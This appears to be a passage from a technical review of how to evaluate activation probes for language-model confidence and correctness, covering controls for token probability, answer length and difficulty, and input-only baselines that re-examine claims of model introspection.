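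The partial correlation left after the standard controls varied between models of similar size. It was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. In Pythia, a series of models trained in nearly the same way, three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads finished training near 0.10, while the others finished between 0.21 and 0.38. One of those three had reached 0.314 early in training, then declined while its predictions kept improving. A probe that adds information beyond output probability in one model may therefore add almost none in another.

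The 60.3% figure doesn't apply directly to answer correctness. When a model's top choice is the token that comes next, the loss is exactly minus the logarithm of the top probability, so the two are closely related by definition. An answer's correctness has no such fixed relationship with its probability.

The signal that passes the controls also seems to have limited practical use. Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens with the worst probe scores in GPT-2, and separately the 20% where the model's top choice had the lowest probability. Errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors, compared with 13.0% for random flagging. On three question-answering datasets, the figure was 10.9% to 13.4% in seven of nine tests, with no random baseline. The probe was close to chance on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.568.

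Carmichael calls the raw probes "confidence-contaminated". This is a fair objection if the claim is that activations reveal something the output doesn't. But output probability is itself a measure of confidence, so overlap with it is no reason to think a probe fails to measure confidence.

A similar correction, called residualizing, works for AUROC. The researcher uses a linear regression to subtract the part of the score that the unwanted variables predict, as Kumaran did with stated confidence, then calculates the AUROC of what is left. Lu did this with the answer's average token log-probability and its length in tokens. The test statistic stayed positive in all eight transfers, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751, so these two variables don't explain why the directions followed the model's verdict.

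In all four models, right but rejected answers about films tended to have higher token probabilities than wrong but endorsed ones. The reverse held in mathematics. Controlling for token probability therefore removes something closer to correctness for films and something closer to self-judgement for mathematics.

### Answer length

Length alone can predict correctness well above chance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token. On 680 answers to GSM8K problems, a classifier that used only length features had an AUROC of 0.687. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.731, and a probe on the activations reached 0.745. Combining all three gave 0.797, which is 0.066 higher than length and token probabilities without the activations (confidence interval 0.021 to 0.112).

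But much of the relationship with length came from how Kirin collected the answers. The model had to stop after 224 tokens, and many answers that counted as wrong were unfinished. On 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers were correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers Kirin could mark were correct. A probe that detected long solutions would have seemed to predict mistakes, when it was partly predicting which answers would reach the token limit.

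Length-matched AUROC removes such effects by comparing only answers of similar length. The researcher sorts the answers into length groups, calculates the AUROC $A_g$ within each group $g$, and weights it by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers in the group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sum_g n_g^+ n_g^- A_g}{\sum_g n_g^+ n_g^-}$$

A score that detects only the length group has a matched AUROC of 0.5, because every remaining pair is a tie. Most scores fall less than this. For example, the cone score in *U-Space* fell from 0.710 to 0.669.

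Matching assumes nothing about how the signal varies with length, whereas residualizing usually assumes a straight line. But wide length groups still mix answers of different lengths, and narrow ones may contain only right or only wrong answers, in which case they drop out of the calculation. Lu matched conflict answers on the total length of question and answer and could keep only 18% to 81% of them, depending on the test.

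The control can also strengthen a result. When Lu tested Llama's film directions on mathematics, matching raised the statistic from 0.138 to 0.415. The two conflict groups had differed greatly in length, which had apparently hidden part of the effect.

### Difficulty that any reader can see

A probe can also predict correctness by detecting how hard a question is in general, as Kadavath and colleagues recognized when they trained models to predict their own success. On synthetic logic questions, Kirin read Ouro's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only cases where Ouro hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations. Adding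 the activations to that baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, within the margin of error.

The probe still ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question (95% interval roughly 64% to 84%, if the pairs are independent). Difficulty is identical within each pair, so the probe detected more than difficulty. However, a language model finetuned to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, which suggests that much of the information could be learned from the text alone. On GSM8K, the comparison within questions was inconclusive.

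The same pattern appears in code. Campos and colleagues found that predictors of whether a program works transferred between benchmarks largely because they detected problems the model tends to fail. The predictors were much less useful for choosing among programs written for the same problem.

Difficulty can't predict correctness in Lu's sample, because each question contributes one right and one wrong answer. But it can predict the model's verdict, since a model may endorse whatever it writes about a familiar film and reject whatever it writes about an obscure one. A direction that tracked only familiarity would then rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Lu checked this by comparing the two answers to each question, and the self-judgement direction still followed the verdict in all eight transfers.

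Input-only baselines address this problem more generally. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used them to re-examine claims that language models can monitor their own activations. In one of the original experiments, Ji-An and colleagues projected Llama 3.1 8B's activations for a set of sentences onto a direction and used the results to sort the sentences into two classes. They then showed the model some of the sentences with their classes and asked it to classify new ones. Its success seemed to show that it could observe its own internal state.

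When the direction was the one along which the activations varied most, Singh and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier did about as well as the model or better. The classifier read only the average of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so it had no access to anything the model computed. The classes evidently depended on easily visible features of the sentences.

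The other version used a direction from a probe trained to recognize unethical actions, so the model could succeed by judging the ethics of each sentence. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe, which gave a direction with no obvious meaning. A model that can observe its activations should still be able to classify sentences along this direction. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to the accuracy of always choosing the more common class.

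A model that fails this relabelled control may still be able to monitor some things, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to learn from a few examples than a meaningful one such as confidence. Singh and colleagues accept that models may have some ability to introspect, but argue that the earlier successes don't demonstrate it.

They also re-examined a study that asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a known fact (the capital of France is Paris) or a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). Both measures had three levels.

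| Method | Llama 3 70B: fact | Llama 3 70B: claim | Gemma 3 27B: fact | Gemma 3 27B: claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Always the most common level | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |

The classifier matched or beat the model without any sign that the prompt contained a conflict. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model saw only 30. But the model's accuracy was so low that there was little apparent self-monitoring to explain.

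An input-only baseline is informative only if it is simple. A model computes its activations from the input, so a baseline powerful enough to rerun the model would match any score taken from those activations. For a confidence score, a reasonable choice is a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer, with the same correctness labels as the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a version trained on the question alone, and it beat their probe on familiar trivia in most models.

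### When a control removes too much

Length and difficulty can carry real information about a model's uncertainty. A model that is unsure may write more because it checks its work or tries several approaches, and it has good reason to be less confident about a hard question. In such cases, a researcher who removes length or difficulty from the score also removes that information.

The earlier simulated example shows how large this effect can be. It has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The evidence averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A score equal to the evidence has an AUROC of 0.76. Suppose weaker evidence makes answers longer, so that length equals minus the evidence plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

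| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.76 |
| Length alone (shorter is better) | 0.69 |
| Score after residualizing on length | 0.67 |
| Score among answers of equal length | 0.69 |

The score has no length bias, yet both controls make it look worse. The same data could come from a score that mixes weaker evidence with a direct response to length, and then the lower figures would be fairer. No calculation on these scores, lengths and correctness labels can show which explanation is true.

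Proof depth and prompt length are crude measures of difficulty, so a score can still partly track difficulty after a researcher controls for both. Comparing answers to the same question removes all differences in question difficulty, but it doesn't measure how well the score separates hard questions from easy ones, an ability that helps a system decide which questions to defer.

It therefore helps to report the ordinary AUROC, the AUROC of the length or difficulty measure alone, and the matched AUROC together. To find out why length matters, a researcher could change it directly, for example by adding neutral sentences to a finished answer and measuring the score again. If the score falls although the content is the same, it depends on length itself. If it stays the same, its original relationship with length more likely came from the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty.
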